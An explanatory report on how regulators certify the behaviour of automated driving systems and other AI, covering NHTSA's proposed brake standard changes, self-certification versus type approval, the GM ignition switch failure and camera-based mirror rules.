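# Certifying AI Behaviour as Regulation Moves from Harm Mitigation to Harm Avoidance

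## What does it mean to certify how an AI system behaves?

Certification is a formal statement, by a product's maker or someone else, that the product meets a stated requirement. Every new car on sale in the United States comes with one. On 26 June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces federal vehicle safety standards, proposed changing what this statement covers for brakes. The brake standard for cars and light trucks, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135, dates from 1995 and assumes a human driver. It requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. For vehicles that no human will ever drive, NHTSA would drop both requirements but keep the limits on stopping distance. NHTSA called whether the brakes come on at the right moment "an independent question relating to Automated Driving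 System (ADS) performance", in a passage quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's rules.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under certain conditions. Engineers call those conditions, which include roads, speeds and weather, the operational design domain. When an ADS is driving, the decision to brake is part of the product the manufacturer has built and sold. Regulators now face the question of what an assurance about that decision could be based on and who should give it. They face the same question for other kinds of AI systems, with which they have less experience.

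### The brake test and the decision to brake

Much of the proposal depends on how "stopping distance" is defined. In the present standard, it runs from when the driver presses the pedal to when the car stops. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in a car without a pedal, it would run from when the ADS transmits its electronic command to brake. NHTSA regards the two as equivalent, and they are equivalent as measures of a brake. The proposal also keeps the current figures, which the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International gives as 70 metres from 100 km/h with cold brakes, and 89 metres with hot ones in at least one of two consecutive stops.

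At 100 km/h, however, a car covers almost 28 metres every second. If an ADS detects an obstacle one second late, the car travels those 28 metres before the measurement begins and still passes the test. The same was always true with a slow human driver, but nobody expected the manufacturer to certify the driver.

Even the hardware test is hard to separate from the software. The old procedure specified how hard the tester should push the pedal. Under the new one, each manufacturer would specify the input, and Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, points out that the industry has not agreed which electronic signal corresponds to a driver's panic stop. Brakes also lose grip as they heat up, and a controller that aims for a set deceleration will raise the pressure to compensate. The proposal does not settle whether testers should leave that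 software running, and so judge brake and controller together, or switch it off and test the hardware alone.

NHTSA has been open about what its brake proposal leaves out. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, promises that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded" and adds that the agency is separately developing requirements for real driving scenarios. NHTSA had not proposed any of those requirements when the brake proposal came out, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also has not taken a position on how passengers should be able to stop a driverless car. According to a representative cited in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, the agency expects manufacturers to provide some means of doing so and expects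 these to differ between manufacturers. NHTSA considers the familiar option, a brake pedal, a hazard in such a car because a passenger could override the ADS by stepping on it, accidentally or deliberately.

The sharpest objection has come from the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of US transport unions. In *TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements* (2026), it asked the agency to start again and set enforceable standards and tests for automated driving before deployment. It cited NHTSA's 8 July letter to developers, which described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Even if one accepts that evidence, there is reason to doubt the remedy, because the existing brake-pedal rule never tested anyone's judgement and keeping it would not make a driverless car brake any sooner. But the rule did guarantee that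 a human in the car could act, and the proposal would remove that guarantee before a standard for the software's judgement exists.

### Before, during and after a crash

William Haddon, a physician who in 1966 became the first head of the federal agency that preceded NHTSA, divided a crash into three phases. Before the crash, things like the driver's sobriety, the brakes and the road surface determine whether it happens. During it, belts and the car's structure determine how much force reaches the people inside. Afterwards, their survival may depend on whether the fuel catches fire and how soon an ambulance arrives. Haddon set these phases against the people, the vehicle and the surroundings in a table that public health researchers still call the Haddon matrix. The table gave a safety agency many more places to intervene than the driver's mistakes, which had until then received most of the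 attention.

The federal standards are numbered by the same phases. Standards in the 100s cover crash avoidance (brakes, lamps, mirrors), those in the 200s cover protecting occupants during a crash (seat belts, roof strength), and those in the 300s cover its aftermath, such as leaking fuel. **Harm mitigation** means limiting injury once an accident has begun, which the 200s and 300s address. **Harm avoidance** means preventing the accident.

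It hardly matters to a mitigation rule who is driving, because a seat belt's anchorage holds or tears loose whatever caused the crash. NHTSA accordingly adapted 13 crashworthiness standards to driverless vehicles in 2022, as Sidley recounts. A few issues remain unresolved. Covington notes that in April 2026 the agency declined to change the rules on seat belt warnings for cars with no driver's seat, saying the matter needed more study. The avoidance standards have taken longer. NHTSA (2019) used FMVSS 135 as its first example of a standard that impeded driverless cars, but the proposal to amend it came seven years later.

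Regulators had avoidance rules from the start, long before AI, and FMVSS 135 is one of them. But nearly all of these rules require equipment for a human driver to use. Wipers and defrosters keep the windscreen clear, and when NHTSA proposed this year to waive the requirement for them in cars without manual controls, it described them as providing visibility "for a person driving the vehicle". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* would drop the gear display on similar grounds. The agency also has to rewrite the rule that puts tyre labels on the "driver's side", because a car without controls does not have one. Under the old arrangement, the car gave the driver a clear view, a display or a pedal, and the driver decided what to do. The state checked the driver separately, through the driving licence.

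Automatic emergency braking is a partial exception. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires new cars to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not. A manufacturer that certifies a car to this standard, FMVSS 127, certifies a machine's decision to brake. That decision is narrow because the system acts in the last moments before a crash, the tests define the scenarios, and a human remains responsible for the rest of the journey. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA moved to push back the compliance deadline.

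An automated driving system (ADS) has no human driver to license. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 policy proposal, London and Danks wrote that an autonomous vehicle needs approval both as a vehicle and as a driver, and that these approvals have traditionally had different bases. Vehicle regulators measure how a function performs in well-defined conditions. Driving examiners give a person a short test and assume that someone who knows the rules and can complete a simple course will manage whatever traffic they meet. That assumption is based on long familiarity with people, and there is no obvious reason it should hold for software.

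Vehicle regulators use performance standards, which set a result to be reached in a defined test and leave the means to the manufacturer. These standards are difficult to apply to the driver's role because they presuppose that someone has already settled the conditions of use. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic suit it. An automated driving system has to recognise its own situation and choose what to do in it. London and Danks doubted that anyone could write a performance standard for that ability, but NHTSA is now trying to write one.

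### Outcomes, internal design and development process

A certificate that covers the driver's judgement, such as a driverless car's decision to brake for pedestrians, could concern the system's outcomes, its internal design or how its maker developed it.

Outcomes take two forms that are easy to confuse. A *test result* is what the car did in a defined trial, such as whether it stopped for a dummy that crossed its path at a set speed. A regulator can have this result before the car goes on sale, and another laboratory can repeat the test, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to stage. A *safety record* is the harm that the system causes or prevents in real use, measured against exposure, such as pedestrians struck per million miles. It includes situations that nobody anticipated, but it takes time and traffic to accumulate, and a bare total can mislead. London and Danks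 regarded a claim such as two million miles without an accident as relatively uninformative because it omits where and in what conditions the car drove.

NHTSA's own plans involve both. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a future rulemaking on how to assess automated driving. The agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and check them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also intends to find metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. The tests need to be objective for legal as much as scientific reasons, because the Vehicle Safety Act, the statute behind the federal standards, requires it.

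Certifying the *internal design* means attesting to what is inside the product. For the car, this might be a second, independent sensor, or code that forces the brakes on whenever that sensor detects an obstacle within a given distance. An inspector can see a brake pedal and, with more effort, read a rule that a programmer wrote. It is much harder to work out a neural network's decisions by inspecting it, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of values set during training rather than chosen individually by engineers.

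A certificate for the *development process* is even less directly about the pedestrian's safety. It covers whether the firm listed the ways its car might fail to detect someone, assigned people to deal with them, tested the remedies and kept monitoring the car after release. A safety management system is the organisation, procedures and responsibilities for doing this throughout a product's life. The firm must often also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

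All of this applies in principle to a chatbot or a software agent. A developer can report how often a model refused dangerous requests in a test, or how many incidents followed its release. The developer can also describe the filters around the model, or let an auditor examine the company's risk procedures.

### A grid of regulatory designs

In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine used two distinctions to classify rules. These replaced the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based", which are often contrasted in arguments about regulation but which the committee found too loose. The first distinction is between rules about *means*, which tell a firm what to do or install, and rules about *ends*, which specify a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. The second is between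 *micro* rules, which address one link in the chain of events that leads to harm, and *macro* rules, which address the harm as a whole. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of rule.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Car: the main brakes must have a foot pedal. AI: a chatbot must show a notice that it is a machine. | Car: the vehicle must stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h. AI: a model must refuse a set share of requests for help with weapons in a defined test. |
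| **Macro** | Car: the manufacturer must run a safety management system. AI: the developer must write and follow a plan for managing severe risks. | Car: the manufacturer must remedy any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. AI: the developer must compensate people whom its system harms. |

The pedal rule is an equipment mandate. It requires a particular device, so it becomes outdated when the device does. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in January that many of its standards specify test inputs and hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. The stopping-distance rule is a performance standard. Management-based regulation requires a firm to find, plan for and control its own risks, and how well it works is an empirical question. The bottom right-hand cell holds general duties and liability.

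Real standards combine requirements from different cells. FMVSS 135 requires a brake pedal and also sets stopping distances, which according to NHTSA "address the primary safety purpose" of the standard. Its parking brake rules are mixed too. The brake must hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope, which is an end, and it must currently be of the friction type, which is a means. NHTSA would delete the friction requirement, which dates from when a parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake. But it would keep another means, the requirement that purely mechanical force keep the brake engaged, because a fully electric brake could release if the power failed. So even while removing old equipment rules, NHTSA sees value in keeping one where it knows exactly which failure it wants to rule out.

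The grid matches the things one can certify fairly well. Internal design belongs with micro means, the development process with macro means, test results with micro ends and the safety record with macro ends. The safety record fits least well, because a manufacturer cannot attest before the sale to what harm will follow. Authorities mostly enforce macro ends afterwards. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation of the driverless-car company Avride after crashes in Texas. According to Covington, the agency questioned how competently the company's automated driving system changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and dealt with stationary objects partly blocking the lane. There is no federal performance standard for automated driving, so NHTSA regulates the software's driving decisions mainly through its power to pursue defects.

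The National Academies committee thought the choice of cell should depend on the hazard and on what the firms and the regulator are capable of.

### Who certifies

American car makers use **self-certification**, in which the maker declares, without prior government approval, that its product complies and is accountable for it afterwards. The European Union and Japan use **type approval**, in which a public authority must approve a car model, based on tests and documents, before anyone may sell it. In **third-party certification**, a private body other than the maker examines the product, as testing laboratories have long done for electrical goods. The maker knows the product best but has the most to gain from a favourable finding. A private certifier has less at stake, though the maker often pays it. A public authority needs staff who understand what they are approving.

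These arrangements can overlap, since a state may require makers to hire a private assessor or may rely on one for its own decision. NHTSA came close to trying this with AV STEP, a voluntary programme it proposed in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies would report on their automated vehicles in return for possible exemptions from the standards, and an independent assessor was essential to the plan. The agency withdrew AV STEP on the day it published the brake proposal. Crowell reports that commenters had raised concerns about the assessor, that industry groups found the reporting too burdensome to make joining worthwhile, and that the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory.

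The choice of who certifies a system is separate from the choice of what to certify. A manufacturer can declare a test result or that it followed a process, and an authority can check either. The UN vehicle rules of June 2026, for instance, include a global regulation on automated driving that countries can adopt whether they use self-certification or type approval.

Another question is how long an approval should last. London and Danks proposed that a public body approve autonomous vehicles in stages, modelled on drug regulation, from simulation and closed tracks to monitored use on real roads, with continuing review after that. The body would approve each vehicle only for the conditions it was meant for. A delivery truck approved to run between a freight terminal and a few fixed depots would need a new evaluation before it could deliver to addresses throughout a city, even if its hardware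 and software had not changed.

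## How do car makers certify their own vehicles?

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A new car can be sold only if it meets every federal safety standard that applies to it and the manufacturer certifies this on a label attached to the vehicle. The government checks compliance afterwards.

### From the standard to the label

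The Act lets NHTSA set minimum standards for how vehicles perform. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. On the last condition, NHTSA's notice on certification (2020) cites a 1972 appeals court ruling, in a case Chrysler brought, that compliance must depend on instrument readings and not on "the subjective opinions of human beings". A standard can therefore limit how far a dummy's chest compresses in a 35 mph crash, but it could not require an automated car to drive prudently unless somebody had first defined prudence in measurable terms.

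A manufacturer can largely decide for itself how to check that a car complies. It does not have to run the official test, or any physical test. Simulations or engineering analysis are enough if the firm exercises "reasonable care", and the law forbids it to issue the certificate if a careful firm would have had reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. NHTSA may expect less of a small firm than of a large one. But NHTSA will use the official test when it checks their cars, so firms have good reason to leave a margin. In 1971 the agency already described it as normal for manufacturers to test under slightly harsher conditions than those in the standard.

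### Checks after the sale

NHTSA buys new cars and pays independent laboratories to test them. The American Automotive Policy Council (2025), which lobbies for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, says the agency had 46 vehicles tested in 2021, a year with 34 new models. The agency picks the cars from dealers' stock, so a manufacturer cannot prepare a special one for testing. If a car fails, the manufacturer can contest the result, and NHTSA will usually ask what basis it had for certifying the car. If the finding stands, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the cars free of charge even if it took reasonable care, though that care may spare it a fine.

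These tests check only what the standards cover, which is "a relatively small part" of a vehicle, according to James Owens, who led NHTSA at the end of the first Trump administration. Everything else falls under a general duty that no vehicle may pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Manufacturers do not certify that they have met this duty. NHTSA enforces it by investigating suspected defects, which it looks for in drivers' complaints and in manufacturers' quarterly reports of deaths, injuries, warranty claims and other signs of possible defects. If a manufacturer itself identifies a safety defect, it has five days to report the defect and must then recall the cars.

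Meeting a standard gives a manufacturer some protection against a defect finding. In one side-impact test, a dummy's head injury score must not exceed 1,000. If a car scores 850, NHTSA cannot declare its side protection defective based on that score, because the agency set the limit at 1,000. It can still find a defect if the system fails sporadically or wears out early. The label is therefore only an assurance that the car would meet the listed standards if NHTSA tested it. On a driverless car, it covers things like the belts, lamps and brakes, but not the driving.

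### Cars that the official test does not fit

Google exposed a gap in this system when it asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that a manufacturer could not certify compliance with a standard unless the agency had some way of verifying it. FMVSS 126, for example, covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. In the official test, a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern while instruments record how the car rotates and slides. Nobody can run that test on a car without a steering wheel, so under NHTSA's 2016 interpretation a manufacturer could not certify such a car, even if its stability control was identical to that of a compliant car. The manufacturer had to seek an exemption or wait for NHTSA to rewrite the test.

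NHTSA withdrew that reading in its notice of December 2020. It now held that the test procedures bind the agency in its own testing and give manufacturers advance notice of how it will test. The procedures are not safety standards in themselves, and a manufacturer need not build a car on which they can be performed. A manufacturer may certify a car without a steering wheel to FMVSS 126 using simulations or tests that steer the car in some other way.

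Manufacturers lose this flexibility when a standard requires a specific device. FMVSS 135 currently requires a brake pedal, so a car without one cannot comply, however well it stops. Its manufacturer needs an exemption unless NHTSA adopts the June 2026 proposal.

The legal argument for the 2020 notice is persuasive. The 2016 letter had in effect turned a method of measurement into a design requirement, without the public rulemaking that such a requirement needs. But the agency acknowledged a loss, because independent testing had long been central to its enforcement. For a car that does not fit the official test, NHTSA said it might run part of the procedure, repeat the manufacturer's own tests or examine the documents behind the certificate. The government therefore depends more on the manufacturer's evidence when a vehicle is more unusual. If NHTSA relies on the documents, it is judging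 the manufacturer's reasoning more than the car, and it needs staff who can find flaws in a simulation.

### From rules to recalls

Congress passed the Safety Act unanimously in 1966 to force safety technology on an industry that believed safety did not sell. It added the recall power "almost as an afterthought", according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017), a history of NHTSA that describes how the courts reversed these priorities.

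Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. Two of the losses involved its most ambitious projects. In the 1972 Chrysler case, the court struck down most of a rule on automatic restraints, such as airbags, because the test was not objective enough. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), another court ruled against its standard on antilock brakes. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which NHTSA could hardly have for technology it was still trying to introduce. Manufacturers could also sue before anyone had tried to comply, so there was no chance to gather that evidence from compliance.

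The Chrysler ruling left one device in place, an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people buckled up. Manufacturers fitted it to 1974 models, and the public hated it. Congress banned it in 1974, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened recalls by making repairs free, doubling the fines and giving NHTSA subpoena power.

NHTSA did much better in court with recalls. In two cases against General Motors, over wheels in 1975 and a steering part in 1977, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a very broad definition of a defect. The agency only had to show more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related component, without identifying the cause or proving that anyone had crashed. Failures that owners caused by overloading their vehicles could also count if such misuse was reasonably foreseeable. In the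 1970s, the White House also began to require cost-benefit reviews for rules, but not for recalls.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes this account. In testimony to Congress in 2013, which Mashaw and Harfst quote, he said that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial body of rules, that recalls had not increased after the court decisions and that judges had not overturned an unusual share of the agency's rules. He accepted that output had dropped, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that such counts don't measure what the rules achieved. They calculate that seven standards, dating from the early 1970s or earlier, accounted for 97.5% of the lives NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002. Recalls for defects, meanwhile, rose 132%, from an average of 6.6 million vehicles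 a year in 1966–1985 to about 15 million in the following three decades, while the average number of registered vehicles grew by 64%.

These figures are good evidence that the agency's work changed, but weaker evidence that judges were the main cause. Mashaw and Harfst themselves call the standstill in rulemaking from 1987 to 2002 "over-determined", because the White House, the agency's political appointees and a powerful committee chairman in Congress all opposed new rules.

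Rulemaking picked up again after 2002, but Mashaw and Harfst found that all eight major safety rules of the following decade largely required what manufacturers were already doing, had promised to do or could easily do. When NHTSA wrote the stability control standard, 29% of new light vehicles had the technology, manufacturers planned to reach 71% by 2011, and 98% of existing systems already met the technical requirements. NHTSA estimated that stability control in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of them, and even that assumed manufacturers would otherwise have stopped at 71%.

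By 2015 NHTSA was also using agreements in place of rules. Together with an insurers' research institute, it got ten manufacturers to promise to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022. The parties were working on performance criteria, but the promise was not legally enforceable. The agency's head at the time argued that such agreements could deliver technology three or four years sooner than a rule.

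A case that NHTSA lost in 1988 suggests that recalls are poorly suited to weaknesses that all driverless cars share. The agency alleged that the rear wheels of General Motors' X-cars locked too early under braking, but it could not identify a broken part, and the evidence showed that the cars were no worse than comparable models. The court held that if NHTSA thought the whole industry's performance inadequate, it had to write a rule. By the same logic, a recall suits a driverless car that has an identifiable fault or handles junctions worse than its rivals do.

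It is also unclear how much recalls improve safety. In a crash survey that NHTSA published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4% of crashes, and poor maintenance explained some of those. One econometric study suggests that a recall reduces accidents in the affected model by about 10%, but critics say it omits confounding factors. The survey is a poor guide to driverless cars, however, because it attributed some 95% of crashes to drivers or road conditions, and driving errors are vehicle faults when software does the driving.

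### Approval before sale

One goal of European type approval is to make companies prove that their systems are safe before they reach the market, according to Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*. Legislators must therefore write rules for automated driving before the technology is on sale, and regulators need enough expertise to avoid demanding the impossible. Nolte and colleagues note that type approval has a reputation for slowing innovation, and that waiting for enabling laws can put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States.

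According to the American Automotive Policy Council, most national authorities in the EU cannot run many of the tests themselves, so they give manufacturers a list of testing companies to choose from. The manufacturer hires one and supplies it with pre-production cars. Later checks on whether the cars on sale match the approved type may involve little more than an audit of the manufacturer's quality-management certificate.

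The council made these points while lobbying Australia to accept American certificates, but the weakness it identifies is real. It cites Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, whose abuses in testing and certification lasted for decades and affected more than 60 models. Volkswagen also used software to cheat official emissions tests. Requiring prior approval does not guarantee independence either, since the US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Europe's AI Act also lets the providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments.

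The best argument for self-certification is speed. NHTSA took from 1991 to 2010 to issue a safety standard for electric vehicles (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*, 2022), but under the American system manufacturers could sell them without waiting for it. Owens adds that regulating too early can kill people. NHTSA required airbags before it understood them well enough, and early models killed or seriously injured people who sat too close to the steering wheel, particularly women. Self-certification is also cheaper for the state, which can sample the cars on sale instead of examining every model.

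The drawback of self-certification is that the burden of proof falls on the regulator. A European manufacturer has to resolve the authority's doubts before it can sell a car, whereas an American regulator has to find a problem and build a case while people are already driving the car. That may be tolerable for a new door latch, which can fail in only a few ways, but the first sign of a problem with a new automated driving system may be a crash.

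Safety comparisons do not settle which system works better, because they do not separate the effect of certification from other causes. A 2016 study for the European Commission, which the American Automotive Policy Council cites, found that European and American cars gave broadly equivalent protection in real front and side crashes. It also found that most cars exceeded the legal requirements by a wide margin, so something other than certification, such as competition or the fear of lawsuits, was probably driving their design. Road deaths in the United States fell by 31% between 2000 and 2013, against an average of 56% across 19 high-income countries, according to official figures that Mashaw and Harfst cite. But those countries also differ in their speed limits, drink-driving laws and seat belt use.

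### The General Motors ignition switch

Self-certification depends on manufacturers reporting what goes wrong after the sale. In the best-known failure of the system, General Motors (GM) did not report that the ignition key turned too easily in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". This stalled the engine, cut the power assistance for the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags.

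In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested the switch and found that every set of samples fell below GM's specification for how hard the key should be to turn (Fortune, 2014). A GM engineer approved the switch anyway. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM later hired to find out why the recall had taken so long, told the Senate that GM's engineers knew from the start of production that the cars could stall, but did not consider this a safety issue (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Those who looked into it in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail as well, so committees debated whether a repair was worth the cost. In 2006 the same engineer authorised a stiffer switch without changing the part number, so for years investigators could not understand why newer Cobalts had such different accident data.

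NHTSA had its own chances to find the defect. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counted 9,266 complaints about the affected models between 2003 and February 2014. In one of the earliest, an Ion driver described the engine shutting off three times after a knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. GM had to sort its reports into 24 broad categories, and put one employee's clear description of the fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling".

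The clearest warning came in 2007, when a Wisconsin state trooper investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and kept the airbags from inflating. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA that June, but the two agency employees who reviewed it didn't note the connection. In November the agency's defects office considered investigating the airbag failures and decided against it, without recording why. The employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over.

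The Office of Inspector General's auditors found that such oversights were likely to recur. In 2014 one person did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each, and set about 90% of them aside. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records and check whether their early-warning reports were complete. The director of the defects office told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system".

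A lawsuit exposed the switch in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they differed. GM did not begin the recall until ten months later, in February 2014. It later admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and the public since spring 2012, according to the official summary *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. GM also accepted an independent monitor under that agreement, which the Justice Department (2015) announced. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

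Sources differ on how many vehicles and people were affected. Bloomberg (2015) reported that GM had recalled 2.59 million small cars to replace the switch, whereas the Inspector General's audit gives 8.7 million vehicles. GM had by then acknowledged 15 deaths, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported a confirmed toll of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

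GM should have rejected the ignition switch in 2002, when it failed the company's own specification, and NHTSA should have caught the defect in 2007. Type approval probably would not have done better, because an authority would have had to ask for the supplier's test results on this one part. A crash test of a Cobalt with the key firmly in "run" would not have revealed the defect, since the airbags would have inflated as they should.

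## What happens when required equipment becomes obsolete?

The US standard on rear visibility, FMVSS 111, requires mirrors so that drivers can clearly see what is behind and beside them. A camera with a screen can now provide that view too. Car makers asked NHTSA in 2014 for permission to sell cars with cameras instead of mirrors, and they were still asking in March 2026.

### Adding a camera and replacing a mirror

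NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019) requires a new passenger car to have one mirror inside and another outside on the driver's side. It also specifies how manufacturers must mount the mirrors and how much of the road they must show. A mirror on the passenger's side is required only if the inside mirror shows too little of the road. These requirements have hardly changed for several decades, though most manufacturers fit more and larger mirrors than they have to.

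Manufacturers may add cameras to cars that have the required mirrors. Since 2013 Honda has offered one in the passenger-side mirror, which shows the area to the right of the car on a screen when the driver signals a right turn. NHTSA requires a camera for reversing, under a 2014 amendment, but it has set no minimum performance for cameras that cover the same view as the mirrors, as NHTSA's *Drivers' Use of Camera-Based Rear Visibility Systems Versus Traditional Mirrors* (2025) notes. A manufacturer may therefore add even a poor camera, but may not replace a mirror with a camera, however good it is. That is reasonable as long as drivers rely on the mirror and treat the camera as an extra.

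In 2016, it became legal in much of the world to replace a car's mirrors with cameras. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published tests for camera systems the year before, and the UN wrote much of that standard into Regulation 46, which most European countries use for type approval. Japan also allowed such cars. By October 2019, only two models with cameras in place of mirrors had gone on sale anywhere: a version of the 2019 Lexus ES, sold only in Japan, and a Volkswagen limited to 250 cars.

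In the United States, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Tesla petitioned NHTSA in 2014, and Daimler Trucks North America followed in 2015. They gave fuel economy as the main benefit, since a small camera creates less drag than a mirror. Neither petition contained objective data on the net effect on safety. NHTSA asked the Alliance and Tesla for more information in 2016 and still had no complete answer three years later, so the petitioners were responsible for part of the delay.

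In October 2019 NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to gather information before deciding whether to propose a rule. The notice contained 21 numbered questions, on subjects from eye strain to the cost of replacing a broken camera.

### What a screen changes for the driver

By then, NHTSA had tested a prototype camera system on an Audi A4 against the mirrors of a similar car. The cameras worked in most conditions and gave a better picture than the mirrors at dawn and dusk. But the screens appeared to squeeze the image horizontally, which made objects narrower and harder to spot. Even in night mode, the screens could be bright enough to interfere with the driver's view of obstacles. Bright lights such as headlamps also tended to bloom, spilling into the dark parts of the picture around them. Raindrops on the lens hid the view.

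Some of these were faults of one prototype. For instance, its blooming and lens flare exceeded the ISO limit in certain conditions, so a regulator applying the ISO standard could have rejected it.

The loss of depth is harder to fix. *Pilot Study of Driver Use of a Camera-Based Visibility System Versus Mirrors* (Mazzae, Satterfield and colleagues, 2023) explains that each eye sees a slightly different image in a flat mirror, as it does when looking directly at the scene, and the brain uses the difference to judge distance. On a screen, everything lies on the same plane. Drivers also can't lean to one side to see more, as they can with a mirror. The head of Gentex, a company that makes camera systems, said in 2018 that roughly 5 to 10% of motorists felt motion sickness or had trouble with depth when viewing the video. NHTSA's researchers had felt these effects themselves, but the agency treated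 the evidence as anecdotal.

Mazzae and colleagues had 11 people drive a car around a test track with cameras and with mirrors, by day and in darkness. Single lane changes took equally long with either, but overtaking a slower car took longer with the cameras. In daylight the drivers also left a longer gap when passing. A longer gap is safer if it is deliberate, but it may also mean that the driver could not tell how far away the other car was. Participants said distances were harder to judge on the screens, especially in daylight. In darkness they looked at the screens for longer at a time. Everyone saw an unexpected object in the road and stopped. Most said they would choose mirrors for everyday driving.

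All 11 participants worked for a contractor at NHTSA's test centre and drove with a single prototype that was new to them. The US standard, FMVSS 111, requires a flat mirror on the driver's side, but this European car had curved mirrors, which do not preserve all depth cues. The cameras might have done worse for judging distance if compared with a flat mirror. Earlier studies that Mazzae and colleagues cite are also inconclusive. Car drivers using cameras tended to want larger gaps before pulling out, while some truck drivers cut in closer after overtaking.

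A camera can also fail in ways that a mirror cannot. NHTSA asked how the system should alert a driver to a malfunction or a software update, and how long the screens would last in extreme temperatures. It also asked whether the cameras should keep running after the engine is off, because people check their mirrors for traffic before opening the door. Velvac, a mirror manufacturer, suggested requiring both a camera and a mirror, so that the driver would still have the mirror if the camera failed. Velvac had an obvious interest in this answer, but its point about failure is sound. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's truck study, *Assessing the impact of mirror technology on driver perception*, covered only normal driving and left hardware failures to later research.

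NHTSA was still running experiments in July 2025, when it sought approval to recruit up to 156 respondents a year for another three years. It says it needs the results to decide what to do next about the 2019 notice. Crash records from countries that already allow these cars might be more informative than more test-track drives, if enough people there have bought them. In March 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the successor to the Alliance that petitioned in 2014, again asked NHTSA to accept cameras in place of mirrors. It wrote that the 2019 notice had identified "a viable regulatory path". That overstates the notice, which called the technology promising and asked for evidence that it was safe.

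### Exemptions for trucks

The change has come faster for trucks because another agency can make exceptions for them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies and their vehicles, requires two mirrors on each truck or bus, one on either side, but it may exempt a product if the result is likely to be at least as safe. FMCSA's *Application for Exemption From Aumovio SE* (2026) describes a request to let trucking companies use Aumovio's cameras instead of mirrors for five years. Aumovio, formerly part of Continental, expects to begin with 50 to 100 vehicles and about 100 drivers. If a camera fails, the company says, the operator would take the truck out of service until the camera is repaired, as with a broken mirror.

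FMCSA has granted several such requests, including five-year exemptions for a system from Safe Fleet, as FMCSA's *Safe Fleet Bus and Rail Application for an Exemption* records, and one from Convoy Technologies. It found that Convoy's cameras showed more than the rule requires and more than the mirrors that manufacturers currently install, according to FreightWaves' *Convoy Technologies granted rear-vision camera exemption for trucks*. Cameras have their clearest advantage in field of view and are weaker on depth and glare. In the car that Mazzae and colleagues tested, each camera covered about 46 degrees, while the two outside mirrors covered roughly 19 and 13 degrees.

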